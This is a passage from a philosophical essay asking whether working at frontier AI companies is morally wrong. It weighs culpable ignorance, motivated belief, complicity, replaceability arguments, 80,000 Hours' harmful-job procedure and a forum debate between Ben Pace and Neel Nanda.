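Miller's objection applies less to workers who have studied the warnings and found them unconvincing than to those who have heard the warnings and ignored them. Barnett and colleagues, for example, wrote a reply to the recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they considered the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They may be badly wrong, but they have examined the argument.

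### When ignorance is itself a fault

Holly Smith's 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance" concerns people who do harm unwittingly because of an earlier failure. In one example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure that causes the ignorance the "benighting act".

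Most people would blame the doctor for not reading the journal. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the injury. He was trying to help when he gave the oxygen, and an equally lazy colleague might have had no premature babies to treat that month. Smith found it surprisingly difficult to justify blaming the doctor more than this luckier colleague. Likewise, an AI engineer who avoids learning about the dangers might be to blame for doing so, but no more to blame if a disaster follows than if it doesn't.

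Failing to inquire is wrong in itself when a person had a duty to find out. Nobody has a duty to investigate every alarming claim. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* pointed out that people constantly hear wild claims, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes, and lack the time or expertise to evaluate them. That is a good excuse for a dentist who hasn't looked into AI risk, but not for an engineer who trains AI models, because she has the expertise and the claim is about her own work.

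In "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), Gideon Rosen argues that blaming such people is much harder to justify than it appears. Suppose the engineer does harm because she doesn't know that her work is dangerous. On Rosen's view, she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not knowing. She is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for some earlier failure, such as not reading about the danger. But perhaps she saw no need to read about it because her colleagues all treated it as science fiction. Then that failure also came from ignorance, and she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for that ignorance.

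This regress can end only at a moment when she knew what she ought to do and didn't do it. Rosen thinks such moments are very hard to identify, because people who neglect something usually persuade themselves at the time that it can wait. He concludes that we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for anything.

William FitzPatrick replied that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or complacency, if we could reasonably have expected better of them. They needn't have noticed at the time that they were being lazy. On this view, if the engineer never felt any need to check because she assumed that people who worry about AI must be fools, that doesn't excuse her.

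Even if Rosen is right, the regress may not go back far for many AI workers. Suppose a colleague sends the engineer a report on dangerous behaviour in the model she is training. She thinks she ought to read it before the next training run, suspects that she won't like it, and archives it unread. She has knowingly failed to do what she thought she should, which is all that Rosen requires. She can tell how often this happens, though outsiders can't easily do so.

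Rosen's argument is also about blame, not whether the act was wrong. Even if it shows that we shouldn't blame the doctor who missed the allergy, she still gave the drug against her evidence. So the regress may excuse ignorant workers, but it doesn't support the first premise.

### Salary, equity and colleagues

Ignorance can also come from wanting to believe something. In 1877, the philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects his old ship needs expensive repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is safe. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. He thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

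People at AI companies face similar temptations. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One adviser had found that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. The adviser guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explained much of this, and recommended that alignment researchers spend part of their careers elsewhere, because they might otherwise stay in a comfortable role, keep getting promoted and never get round to the most important safety work.

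Another adviser would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with AI researchers, came to appreciate the systems they could build, and ended up agreeing that AI risk is overblown. This could happen even if the person never heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The adviser favoured taking such jobs to learn skills only if people kept some friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risks. A third adviser thought that people should avoid financial or psychological situations that make it hard to leave, and should keep asking themselves whether they could still leave.

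These replies are several years old and are impressions from people chosen for their knowledge of the question. They also can't show how much of the optimism comes from working at the companies. Optimists are more likely to apply and pessimists to quit, so a company's staff could be unusually optimistic even if working there changed nobody's mind.

Carlsmith discussed the same danger when he joined Anthropic. He thinks people's views are easily influenced by those around them, and was glad to have published many of his own before he joined. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but wouldn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He also noted that anyone with influence over a company's safety decisions, unlike an ordinary investor, can directly affect how it trades safety against the value of its equity.

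Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether someone gains or loses money by warning about AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that a warning might be more credible from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. Another consideration was that listeners struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and some think talk of extinction is itself a kind of advertising.

Motivated belief weakens the defence, though a bad motive doesn't make a belief false. Critics of the companies can also gain their friends' approval and protect their reputations by holding certain opinions. But an engineer who knows that her salary, equity and colleagues all make one conclusion more comfortable has evidence that her confidence in it is less reliable than it feels. If her estimate of the risk has fallen from 10% to 1% since she joined, she should be able to say which argument or result changed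 her mind, and whether it would have persuaded her before she had the job. If she can't, she has some reason to go back to the higher figure.

### The worker who puts the chance of harm at 25%

The belief argument becomes much weaker when a worker takes the danger seriously. In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told Rob Wiblin that the odds of things going well were roughly 50/50 even if humanity stayed reckless. That estimate is about the world, and someone could accept it while being nearly certain that his own work makes a catastrophe less likely. Thomas's 25% does more damage to the argument because it is about his own work.

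Thomas still doesn't believe, in the everyday sense, that his work is harmful, since he thinks it probably isn't. But a doctor who thinks a drug has a one-in-four chance of killing her patient doesn't believe it will kill him either. If he dies, nobody would accept "I didn't think it would kill him" as a defence, even though it's true.

Parfit's belief-relative sense of "wrong" doesn't settle whether Thomas acts wrongly. An act is wrong in this sense if it would be wrong were the agent's beliefs true. Thomas believes there is a 25% chance of immense harm, and even if that is true, we still have to decide whether it is wrong to act at those odds.

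TFD's version of the bar doesn't exempt him either, because it applies to people who believe that the company they support has "a relatively high chance of causing great harm". TFD gives no figure, but 25% would count as high for almost any other product. Carlsmith, who rates the danger from Anthropic as serious, seems to meet the condition too. He has a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting permissibly, but he doesn't base it on disbelief in the danger.

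Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed that a limit on the acceptable chance of harm can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. This is a problem for repairing the first premise with such a limit. The limit can't be zero, or nobody would be allowed to drive, so suppose it is 5% for killing someone. If each of two acts has an independent 4% chance of killing a different person, each is allowed, but doing both has a nearly 8% chance of killing at least one of them, which is over the limit. An engineer's year consists of hundreds of small tasks, nearly all of which would pass such a test individually.

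A better defence is that the work also reduces risk. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation. The surgeon thinks there is a 75% chance that operating would cut this to 30%, and a 25% chance that it would be a horrible mistake and raise it to 90%. His overall chance of dying if she operates is 45%, so the operation is slightly better than doing nothing. But if a successful operation would cut the risk only to 40%, and the chance of a horrible mistake is still 25%, his overall chance of dying rises to 52.5% and she should not operate.

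So Thomas needs to show that his work is like the first operation. In the comment that gives the 25% figure, he says only that he thinks the work reduces existential risk on net. Even if he showed this, his case would still differ from the surgeon's, because she can ask her patient for consent and an AI company can't ask everyone it might endanger. His doubts about whether the harm will happen don't establish that the expected good can justify the risk, or that no separate rule forbids imposing it, so he needs to argue for both.

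If the first premise were true, Thomas would also be worse off for having thought about the question. A colleague who has never considered the danger, and would put it at zero if asked, could use the belief defence in full, while Thomas would lose it by being careful and candid. A constraint that depends on evidence doesn't have this result. If the evidence available to both of them supports a risk of about 25%, the colleague is taking the same risk with other people's lives and needs the same justification.

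## Taking a harmful job in order to do good

Many people at AI companies accept that their employer does some harm, but defend their jobs by claiming that things would go worse without them. Some expect that a more reckless person would otherwise have the job. Others think the good they do there outweighs the harm. Drake Thomas, who thinks there is a 25% chance that his own work is a horrible mistake, needs an argument of this kind. Philosophers were discussing such jobs long before AI companies existed, and their standard example is a chemist.

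### George and the keener rival

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory's work will continue without George. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably speed up the research. This worries the older man and is one reason he wants George to have the job.

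Bernard Williams invented George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, should apparently tell him to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. They should also find this answer obvious, but Williams thought it was wrong.

Williams complained that utilitarians leave out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". If George takes the job, he develops weapons. If he refuses, his rival develops them, and George has only failed to prevent it. A utilitarian sees no difference between the two except in their results. George's opposition to the weapons may also be one of the convictions he has built his life on. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside such a conviction because somebody else's plans have changed which choice has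 the best results. He called this an attack on the man's integrity, meaning the connection between what he believes in and what he does.

Williams didn't think a utilitarian could justify George's refusal by counting how miserable the job would make him. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, then by those standards it is irrational for George to feel guilty about taking it, and a utilitarian can't consistently give such feelings much weight.

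Williams thought people may sometimes do harm that others would otherwise do. In his companion story, Jim, a traveller, meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one, and the captives beg Jim to agree. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. He didn't fully explain why the cases differ, but Jim would save nineteen people who are standing in front of him and want him to act, whereas George would slow a research programme by an unknown amount.

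An engineer who believes that nobody should build superintelligence, but is offered a job helping to build it, is in much the same position as George. He can probably find other well-paid work, though, so he lacks George's excuse of needing the job to support his children. An engineer without that belief wouldn't compromise his integrity by accepting. Yet it would be strange if only the first engineer had a reason to refuse, because both would be building the same thing. Integrity gives George a special reason to stay away from weapons work, but it doesn't explain why a chemist who likes weapons should stay away too.

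### How much does a helper share in the wrong?

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had stayed at home. If each were responsible only for the difference he made, hardly any of them would be responsible for the roughly 25,000 deaths. Kutz concludes that someone who intentionally takes part in a joint act is accountable for what the group does, whether or not his own part makes a difference.

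On this view, an airman can't defend himself by pointing out that somebody else would have flown the plane. But a receptionist and an engineer at the same company both do their part in a joint project, and the engineer seems to bear much more responsibility.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) treat complicity as a matter of degree. They drew on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, where helping the wounded can also mean helping the people who wounded them. They argue that a person is complicit only if she contributes to someone else's wrong other than by accident, and knows she is contributing or is to blame for not knowing. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. They don't count people who plan and commit a wrong together as accomplices, because each of them is fully responsible for it.

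A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility for a wrong she contributes to depends on how freely she acted, whether she knew she was contributing, and whether she knew the act was wrong. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but bears no responsibility or blame for it.

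To apply the formula to an AI company, one has to say what the company did wrong. Suppose it releases a powerful model knowing that its tests for dangerous behaviour were inadequate. Let the badness of this be 10. This score and the others below are invented. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose from 0 to 2.

| Role | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
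|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training: wants to beat a rival to release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Safety research: ran the tests and asked for more time | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Policy: lobbied against a law requiring better tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Office support: books the meeting rooms | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

The safety researcher knows better than anyone how weak the tests were, so she can't claim ignorance. She contributes because the mere fact that she tested the model reassures customers. The policy officer's score depends almost entirely on what he does with his job. If he had drafted the company's release rules and tried to get people to follow them, his contribution might be 0.1 and his shared purpose 0, which would lower his blame to 0.8.

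The formula leaves out any good a person does. If the safety researcher had stopped two worse releases the year before, she would still score 1.8 for this one. Lepora and Goodin consider such good separately. They think contributing to a wrong is itself wrong, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. That condition matters for people at AI companies, who usually have other ways to do good.

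Complicity also cannot show that AI work is wrong in the first place. If the company did nothing wrong by releasing the model, its staff have no wrongdoing to be complicit in. Critics therefore have to identify what the company did wrong before they can divide up the blame.

### If somebody else would do it anyway

More recently, William MacAskill (2013) has defended the older chemist's argument. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, he argues that it can be good to take a well-paid but controversial job in order to give most of the money away. Suppose a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week, and a slightly worse doctor would otherwise have had her job and saved nine. By taking the job, she saves one additional life a week, not ten.

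MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie turns down a job at an oil company, another engineer will take it and cause just as much pollution. So she makes nobody worse off by accepting, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill thinks that if the world's poorest people understood this, they would all ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, who shoots someone who would have died anyway.

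A worker would often harm different people from the ones her replacement would have harmed. A wheat speculator, for instance, would make different trades. MacAskill thinks she may still take the job if the harm is a side effect of what she is trying to do. If she would do less harm than her replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she would do as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die. The pilot couldn't justify killing 100 civilians to save 101, and the worker too would have to do much more good than harm.

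MacAskill's *Doing Harm Through Law?* gives the example of a lawyer for a drug company who might persuade her firm to drop the cases that would hurt poor patients most. Many people who join AI companies to make them safer hope to do something similar.

MacAskill's best real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately kept the factories inefficient. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to working for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler was right to do it. In reply to Williams, he cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

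These examples show that working for a bad employer isn't always wrong, but they are harder to copy at an AI company. Schindler could cheat his customers with a clear conscience because they were committing genocide. An AI engineer who accepts a salary and then secretly works slowly deceives an employer with a much better claim to honest work, and his manager would probably notice. So he can seldom promise to do less harm than his replacement by doing the job badly, as Schindler did. He has to do the harmful part of the job properly and hope to do enough good in other ways.

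### Why replaceability is a weak excuse

MacAskill does not defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men, drug dealers and camp guards. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that replaceability alone does not rule them out, since someone else is usually willing to sell the drugs. MacAskill doubts that a morally sensitive person could bear to do such work, but the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools and probably saw himself as a national hero.

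In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that some acts, such as gross violations of people's rights, are wrong in themselves, so it doesn't matter who else would do them. In his view, replaceability is relevant only when a job does harm indirectly, as part of a larger system. The essay's author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him. Together the doses kill him, and each man's job still seems reprehensible.

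Chappell could answer that the ten men have agreed to commit a murder, which is wrong in itself however they divide the work. AI engineers have not agreed to kill anyone. But the example still shows that having a small share is no excuse when the joint act is wrong, as Kutz also thought about the bombers. If knowingly endangering everyone is also wrong in itself, engineers can't excuse their part by saying that it was small or that others would have done it.

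80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives a simpler example. If a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. This is wrong even though the victim is no worse off, so MacAskill's point that nobody is worse off in Sophie's case is not enough to justify what she does. Jim has a far better excuse for shooting, because nineteen people live if he does.

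Replaceability is a better argument for declining to do good than for doing harm. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Michael Cholbi imagines a biochemist called Gina who could lobby for a drug that would save hundreds of babies a year, but would rather do laboratory research. Cholbi doesn't think she has to lobby, since several of her classmates could do it just as well. He thinks people owe the world only their fair share of good work. But he rules out jobs that are wrong in themselves, such as developing deadlier microbes for warfare. On this view, George may not justify making weapons by arguing that his classmates would make them if he didn't.

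The argument is also weaker in practice because replacement is rarely one for one. The employer may fail to fill the post at the same salary. If it does hire someone else, that person will probably be worse at the job, since they weren't the employer's first choice. Suppose an engineer would do 100 units of harmful work a year. If she declines, there is a 20% chance that the post stays empty, and otherwise her replacement does 90 units. Her accepting then adds 100 − (0.8 × 90) = 28 units on average. That is much less than 100, but it is still a large harm if the total harm is very large.

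Even this leaves out what happens to the runner-up. George's keen rival, for example, would presumably take his enthusiasm to another weapons laboratory. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that one decision sets off a chain of replacements. The engineer who just missed the job will take one at another AI company, displacing someone who then looks elsewhere, and so on. If companies are short of engineers, the chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty, and the industry has gained one worker. If there are plenty of engineers, the weakest one eventually leaves, and the industry has replaced him with someone better.

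80,000 Hours popularised the replaceability argument in its early days, and apologised in 2015 for making it look too simple. It admitted using the argument to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. It also pointed out that people use replaceability to dismiss the good they would do at a charity, which is the same mistake. A safety researcher who says her company would have got her commercially useful results from somebody else should ask whether the same is true of her safety results.

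### The 80,000 Hours procedure

80,000 Hours has also published a procedure for judging individual jobs, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. It starts from a strong presumption against any job that directly does serious harm, even if the good seems to outweigh it. Such a job may violate people's rights, damage the worker's character and reputation, or make similar jobs more respectable for people who don't intend to do good with them. The worker has probably overestimated the benefits, especially if she stands to gain money or status. There is often a similar, harmless job that is almost as good.

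It then distinguishes four situations:

1. The job does more harm than good, like killing three people to save one. Nobody should take it.
2. The job does more good than harm, but the harm breaks a moral rule, like killing one person and using his organs to save five. One should still refuse.
3. The job does more good than harm, and the harm is permissible, like telling a lie to save three lives. One may take it, unless there is something better to do.
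4. The job isn't harmful after all. The only question is whether another job would do more good.

The hard part is deciding whether a job that does more good than harm still breaks a moral rule. The procedure has three steps for deciding this.

The first is to compare all the benefits with all the harms, including the hidden ones. If the harms are larger, the person should not take the job.

The next step is to ask whether the benefits are, with high confidence, about 100 times the harms. If so, they plausibly outweigh even the violation of a moral rule. Someone with more consequentialist views might accept a ratio of 10, while a stricter deontologist might want more than 1,000.

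If the benefits are larger than the harms but less than 100 times larger, it is probably best to refuse the job if any of four conditions holds. The first is that the worker would be harming people as a means to her end. A terrorist does this when he kills civilians because their deaths serve his cause, whereas a pilot who bombs an arms factory would be glad if the civilians all escaped. The second is that the people she makes worse off do not consent. Someone who loses to a friend at poker has no grievance unless the friend cheated. The third is that someone is being exploited, as critics say sweatshop workers are, and the fourth is that the arrangement is unjust. But if the harm is only a side effect, 80,000 Hours thinks benefits of perhaps 2 to 5 times the harm may be enough.

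These numbers have very little support. The figure of 100 comes from 80,000 Hours' "rough impression of the literature", and the organisation cites no source for the range of 2 to 5. Philosophers mostly test their intuitions about such thresholds on stories in which a few people die and the outcome is certain. 80,000 Hours warns that its figures assume certainty about the size of the harms and benefits, and that real uncertainty calls for more caution. Nobody has shown that the same ratios make sense for tiny changes in the chance of a global catastrophe.

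The procedure works better when one can estimate the harm. In its main example, someone in finance earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity, which 80,000 Hours values as highly as giving $4 million to random Americans. It found a rough estimate that such a worker does about $70,000 of damage to the economy, so the benefits are more than 50 times the harm. Even that isn't clearly enough to excuse breaking a moral rule, so one would still have to ask whether the particular job involved deceiving or exploiting anyone.

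### One AI job, four verdicts

Suppose an AI company offers an engineer called Nadia a job. She would spend most of her time making training more efficient and the rest testing models for dangerous behaviour. She estimates that each year her tests would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 6 in a billion, while her other work would raise it by 2 in a billion. By her estimates, with 8 billion people alive, her tests would save 48 lives a year in expectation and her other work would cause 16 deaths, so the benefits are three times the harms.

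She therefore passes the first step and fails the test of 100 to 1. She isn't endangering people as a means, because her tests would work just as well if her efficiency improvements were harmless. A ratio of 3 is within the range that 80,000 Hours allows for side effects. But the people she endangers haven't consented, and under the procedure one such answer is probably enough reason to refuse. The procedure doesn't specify which matters more, the lack of consent or the fact that the harm is a side effect. If lack of consent is decisive, almost no job that adds to the risk of extinction could pass with a ratio below 100, since no company has asked the world's population for consent.

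The verdict also depends heavily on her estimate of the harm, as the table shows. The benefit stays at 6 in a billion throughout.

| Added risk from her other work | Benefit divided by harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in a billion | 120 | Accept, if she is confident and has no better option |
| 2 in a billion | 3 | Perhaps accept as a side effect; refuse if consent is decisive |
| 4 in a billion | 1.5 | Probably refuse |
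| 10 in a billion | 0.6 | Refuse |

The largest estimate of harm is 200 times the smallest, but informed people disagree at least this much. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted anonymously about capabilities jobs couldn't agree whether such work does any harm. One thought its main effect was to hasten the destruction of everything. Another listed considerations on both sides that seemed about equally strong, including that faster progress might leave fewer companies in the race at the critical time. A third thought work on the bottlenecks to more general AI was probably harmful if published, but that the label "capabilities" revealed little about other projects.

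Nadia's answer also depends on what she assumes about her replacement. If somebody else would do most of the efficiency work but none of the testing, she might count only 28% of the harm and all of the benefit, which would raise her ratio from 3 to nearly 11. If her replacement would do both parts of the job equally well, both figures shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 3. Because she wants the job, she could also easily overestimate the value of her tests. If she has overestimated it by a factor of two, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. She should be suspicious if she finds herself choosing the assumptions that favour taking the job.

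The procedure still helps her by showing that her case depends on the testing, so she could ask the company for a job doing only testing. If that removed nearly all the harm, she would no longer need to know whether the right threshold is 3 or 100.

80,000 Hours gives similar advice in its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, which it substantially revised in 2024. It thinks some of these jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and suggests considering safety research, information security, governance and the design of safety policies. But it thinks the overwhelming majority of roles speed up the development of dangerous systems, even if only by selling products or attracting investors. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that has speeding up this development as a primary effect, though it allows exceptions, for instance where an unusually responsible company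 might keep less careful ones from taking the lead.

The review treats building larger models as more worrying than the work that follows pretraining. That distinction looks weaker now that companies have made large gains by training models further with reinforcement learning. The review's discussion of replaceability remains more convincing. A company that offers someone a job presumably thinks she will do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do more harm than that candidate. The review also holds that someone who believes her work would be harmful overall has a strong moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would do it instead.

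### Working for an employer that does more harm than good

Some critics argue that nobody should work for a frontier AI company, whatever the job, because such companies are net negative (they do more harm than good). Joe Carlsmith considered this argument before joining Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic is probably net positive, though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he also thinks this question is "not a decisive crux", provided that his own work there would do good.

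Carlsmith accepts a presumption against joining a harmful organisation, because a new employee will usually strengthen whatever it is already doing. But the employee's own work may do enough good to outweigh this. He knows people concerned about safety who work at places he considers much more likely to be net negative than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He has the same intuition about safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. If these intuitions are reliable, the fact that an employer is net negative isn't enough to show that working there is wrong.

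He is right about the logic. An asbestos company in the 1950s may have done far more harm than good, but a staff doctor who got the dust measured and the worst workshops closed could have saved lives. It would be odd to tell her to resign because of the company's overall record, unless her staying helped it keep going. Someone can also do harmful work for an organisation that does good overall.

This defence covers fewer people than it might seem to. The asbestos doctor is useful because she opposes part of what the company does. A salesman at the same company has no such excuse, because he does good only if the company does. Most capabilities workers are in the salesman's position. Thomas, who defends his work at Anthropic but not the same work elsewhere, would lose most of his case if Anthropic turned out to be no better than its rivals. His case depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic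 is net negative.

Carlsmith's evidence is also rather weak. He relies on his intuitions about people he knows and admires, some of whom he was about to join. Those intuitions may mostly reflect how much good he thinks they do, which wouldn't show that they are breaking no moral rule. But even Mikhail Samin, a harsh critic of the company, grudgingly makes an exception for alignment work there.

A more serious problem arises when many people reason this way. Suppose 50 safety researchers each consider joining a company, and each would do 2 units of good there. Their presence as a group makes the company look responsible, which helps it raise money and avoid regulation, and this does 300 units of harm. The company would look just as responsible with 49 of them, so each researcher correctly concludes that joining would do good, but together they do 100 units of good and 300 of harm.

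Carlsmith mentions this kind of consideration but doesn't develop it. He notes that, on some versions of consequentialism, people should consider how their choices correlate with other people's. He doesn't think this gives Anthropic a reason to shut down unilaterally, because some competitors intend to race ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's. This reply is weaker when applied to safety researchers, who have read the same arguments and often know one another. They are much more likely to decide alike, so each has good reason to ask what would happen if they all joined. Carlsmith admits that he is adding to an already worrying concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, and accepts this as a downside.

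The amount of harm depends partly on what the researchers do after they join. If the harm comes from making the company look safer than it is, each researcher can reduce it by saying publicly what she thinks the company is doing wrong, as Carlsmith did when he took the job. A researcher who keeps her doubts to herself while the company advertises her presence should consider herself partly responsible for that harm.

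## Is there a rule against helping to build a technology that could kill everyone?

Nadia, the engineer with the job offer, compared the lives her tests might save with the deaths her other work might cause. Some critics of AI companies think she should never have made the comparison. They believe a moral rule forbids helping to build a technology that could kill everyone, and that good intentions don't make it permissible to break that rule, just as they wouldn't make it permissible to murder somebody.

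Commenters on Samin's shortform page debated this at length. One argued from ordinary professional ethics that, in a field where mistakes can kill, engineers shouldn't keep releasing more advanced products when their own chief executive sees a double-digit chance that the technology will cause human extinction.

A reader asked about an employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI, but 30% if another company does. This employee could accept that the technology might kill everyone and still want Anthropic to build it first. Somebody else pointed out that competing doesn't cut the risk by 15 points, because Anthropic may not come first, and its rivals may build the technology afterwards anyway. If competing gives Anthropic a 20% chance of being first, and we ignore what its rivals do later, the overall risk falls from 30% to 27%. If the extra competition also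 makes everyone hurry, adding 4 points to both of the employee's figures, the risk rises to 31% instead. The reader agreed that the effect of competing was not the difference between the employee's two figures.

### The argument about doomsday machines

The most persistent participants were Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had previously worked at Anthropic. Pace defended the constraint. Nanda argued only that a plan to build such a technology could be permissible if it made extinction less likely. He still thought it was bad that Anthropic was speeding up AI development.

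Pace agrees that results matter in the end, but he thinks people get better results by keeping to firm rules, because they are bad at predicting what will happen if they break one. Suppose an assassin is about to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. Pace thinks the state should still prosecute you for murder if you accept. He thinks hindsight shows where the rules should have been. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, might regret particular deals, but Pace would tell him he shouldn't have taken his customers' deposits. If humanity destroyed itself with AI, Pace thinks the natural place to have drawn the line would be at building the machine and competing to build it first.

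Nanda replied that they would then be disagreeing about the consequences of a rule rather than the consequences of an action. The rule against murder has good consequences because nearly everyone accepts it and things generally go well when people don't kill each other. If Anthropic alone refrained from building advanced AI, the other companies would carry on. Nanda would call a company highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction, since it could then remove the risk by stopping. He didn't think Anthropic could do that.

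Pace argued that the rule applies even if others are already breaking it, just as you shouldn't join in if your neighbours start murdering people. Pace also argued that a rule can apply before society has accepted it, because otherwise nobody could object to a new kind of wrong until everyone else did. Nanda was reluctant to apply ordinary moral rules to something so far outside the experience that produced them. Pace answered that people haven't had centuries to develop moral intuitions about web forums either, yet they can tell that running fake accounts there is unethical.

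Pace's point about prediction is somewhat persuasive here. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders who worried about what other developers would do with the technology and thought their own company would be safer. They can't all be the safest. An employee who is confident in the figures of 15% and 30% should remember that people at rival companies may believe the same thing with the companies swapped. But people's poor judgement supports a rule only if following the rule is reliably safer. When someone refrains from murder, the intended victim usually lives. Nanda denies that refraining from AI work is safe in the same way, and most of the examples the two exchanged were about this.

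### Bob, the surgeon, the third party and the bomb

In Pace's first example, several people are planning to murder Bob. Pace thinks their plans don't make it permissible for you to murder Bob yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work.

That is true, but how we judge the example depends on what you are trying to do. Suppose a hired gunman would have a 90% chance of killing Bob, and you take the contract instead, with an 80% chance. If you want Bob dead, or want the money and will try your best to kill him, you are still acting as a murderer, even though you are less likely to succeed. If you took the contract in order to miss, you are trying to save him, and he would probably be grateful. AI engineers don't want anyone to die, so the example gives them an intention they lack. Nanda suggested replacing "murder" with "taking actions that may lead to death". Pace fairly objected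 that this phrase covers both murder and blogging about extinction.

Nanda's own example was a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The surgeon introduces a new risk but lowers the patient's overall chance of dying. Pace answered that surgeons need consent. If a surgeon operated on an unwilling patient and killed him, his family could take her to court, however good the odds had been.

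Surgeons do sometimes operate without consent, when a patient arrives unconscious and will die before anyone can ask him. They assume that he would agree. This exception doesn't help AI companies much, because there is time to explain the risk to the public and ask whether they accept it.

Pace compared the AI companies to political factions whose supporters want to commit genocide against their neighbours. He argued that a senior official who didn't particularly want a genocide, and who only did paperwork, would still bear responsibility if his faction carried one out. He also said that having two such factions wouldn't justify founding a third whose supporters wanted the same thing but whose leaders were wiser. Nanda was completely comfortable with a third faction in that situation, because he thought it could make genocide less likely in many ways, even if its supporters wanted bad things.

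They may have been imagining different kinds of party. If the leaders give their followers speeches and seats in parliament while steering them away from violence, Nanda seems right. If the leaders have to hand out weapons to keep their followers from joining the other factions, they are preparing the genocide they hope to prevent. An AI company that must build more powerful models to keep its customers and influence is more like the party that hands out weapons.

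Nuclear disarmament is the hardest example for Pace. Nanda favours mutual disarmament and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but he doesn't think a country should give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and he asked whether Pace's rule would require that. Pace wasn't sure. He thought that if nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's existence, a country should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm, and plausibly should disarm alone. He deserves credit for accepting what his rule implies, but many people would see that implication as a reason to reject the rule.

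Another commenter on Samin's page argued that nuclear weapons create different incentives from AI. A country wants a bomb because its enemy has one, and once both have one, neither wants to use it. An AI that nobody can control would kill its builders too, so having one doesn't deter anybody. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't rebut Nanda's point that a company at the frontier may have more influence over rules and safety practices than one that has left.

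Eventually Pace described two kinds of AI company that he might consider only morally murky. One would loudly tell the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and that they should shut its industry down, and would lobby hard for this. The other would commit never to develop or release frontier capabilities, its employees would commit not to do so elsewhere, and it would use its work to teach society about the danger. He didn't think any existing company resembled either. Nanda took these exceptions to mean that they agreed in principle and disagreed only about how much a company would have to do to qualify.

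That isn't quite right, because Pace's exceptions depend on how the company behaves, not on how much it expects to reduce the risk. Still, they show that his rule is not absolute. An engineer at the first kind of company would be helping to build the machine, but Pace might not condemn her outright.

### Alexander's search for the rule

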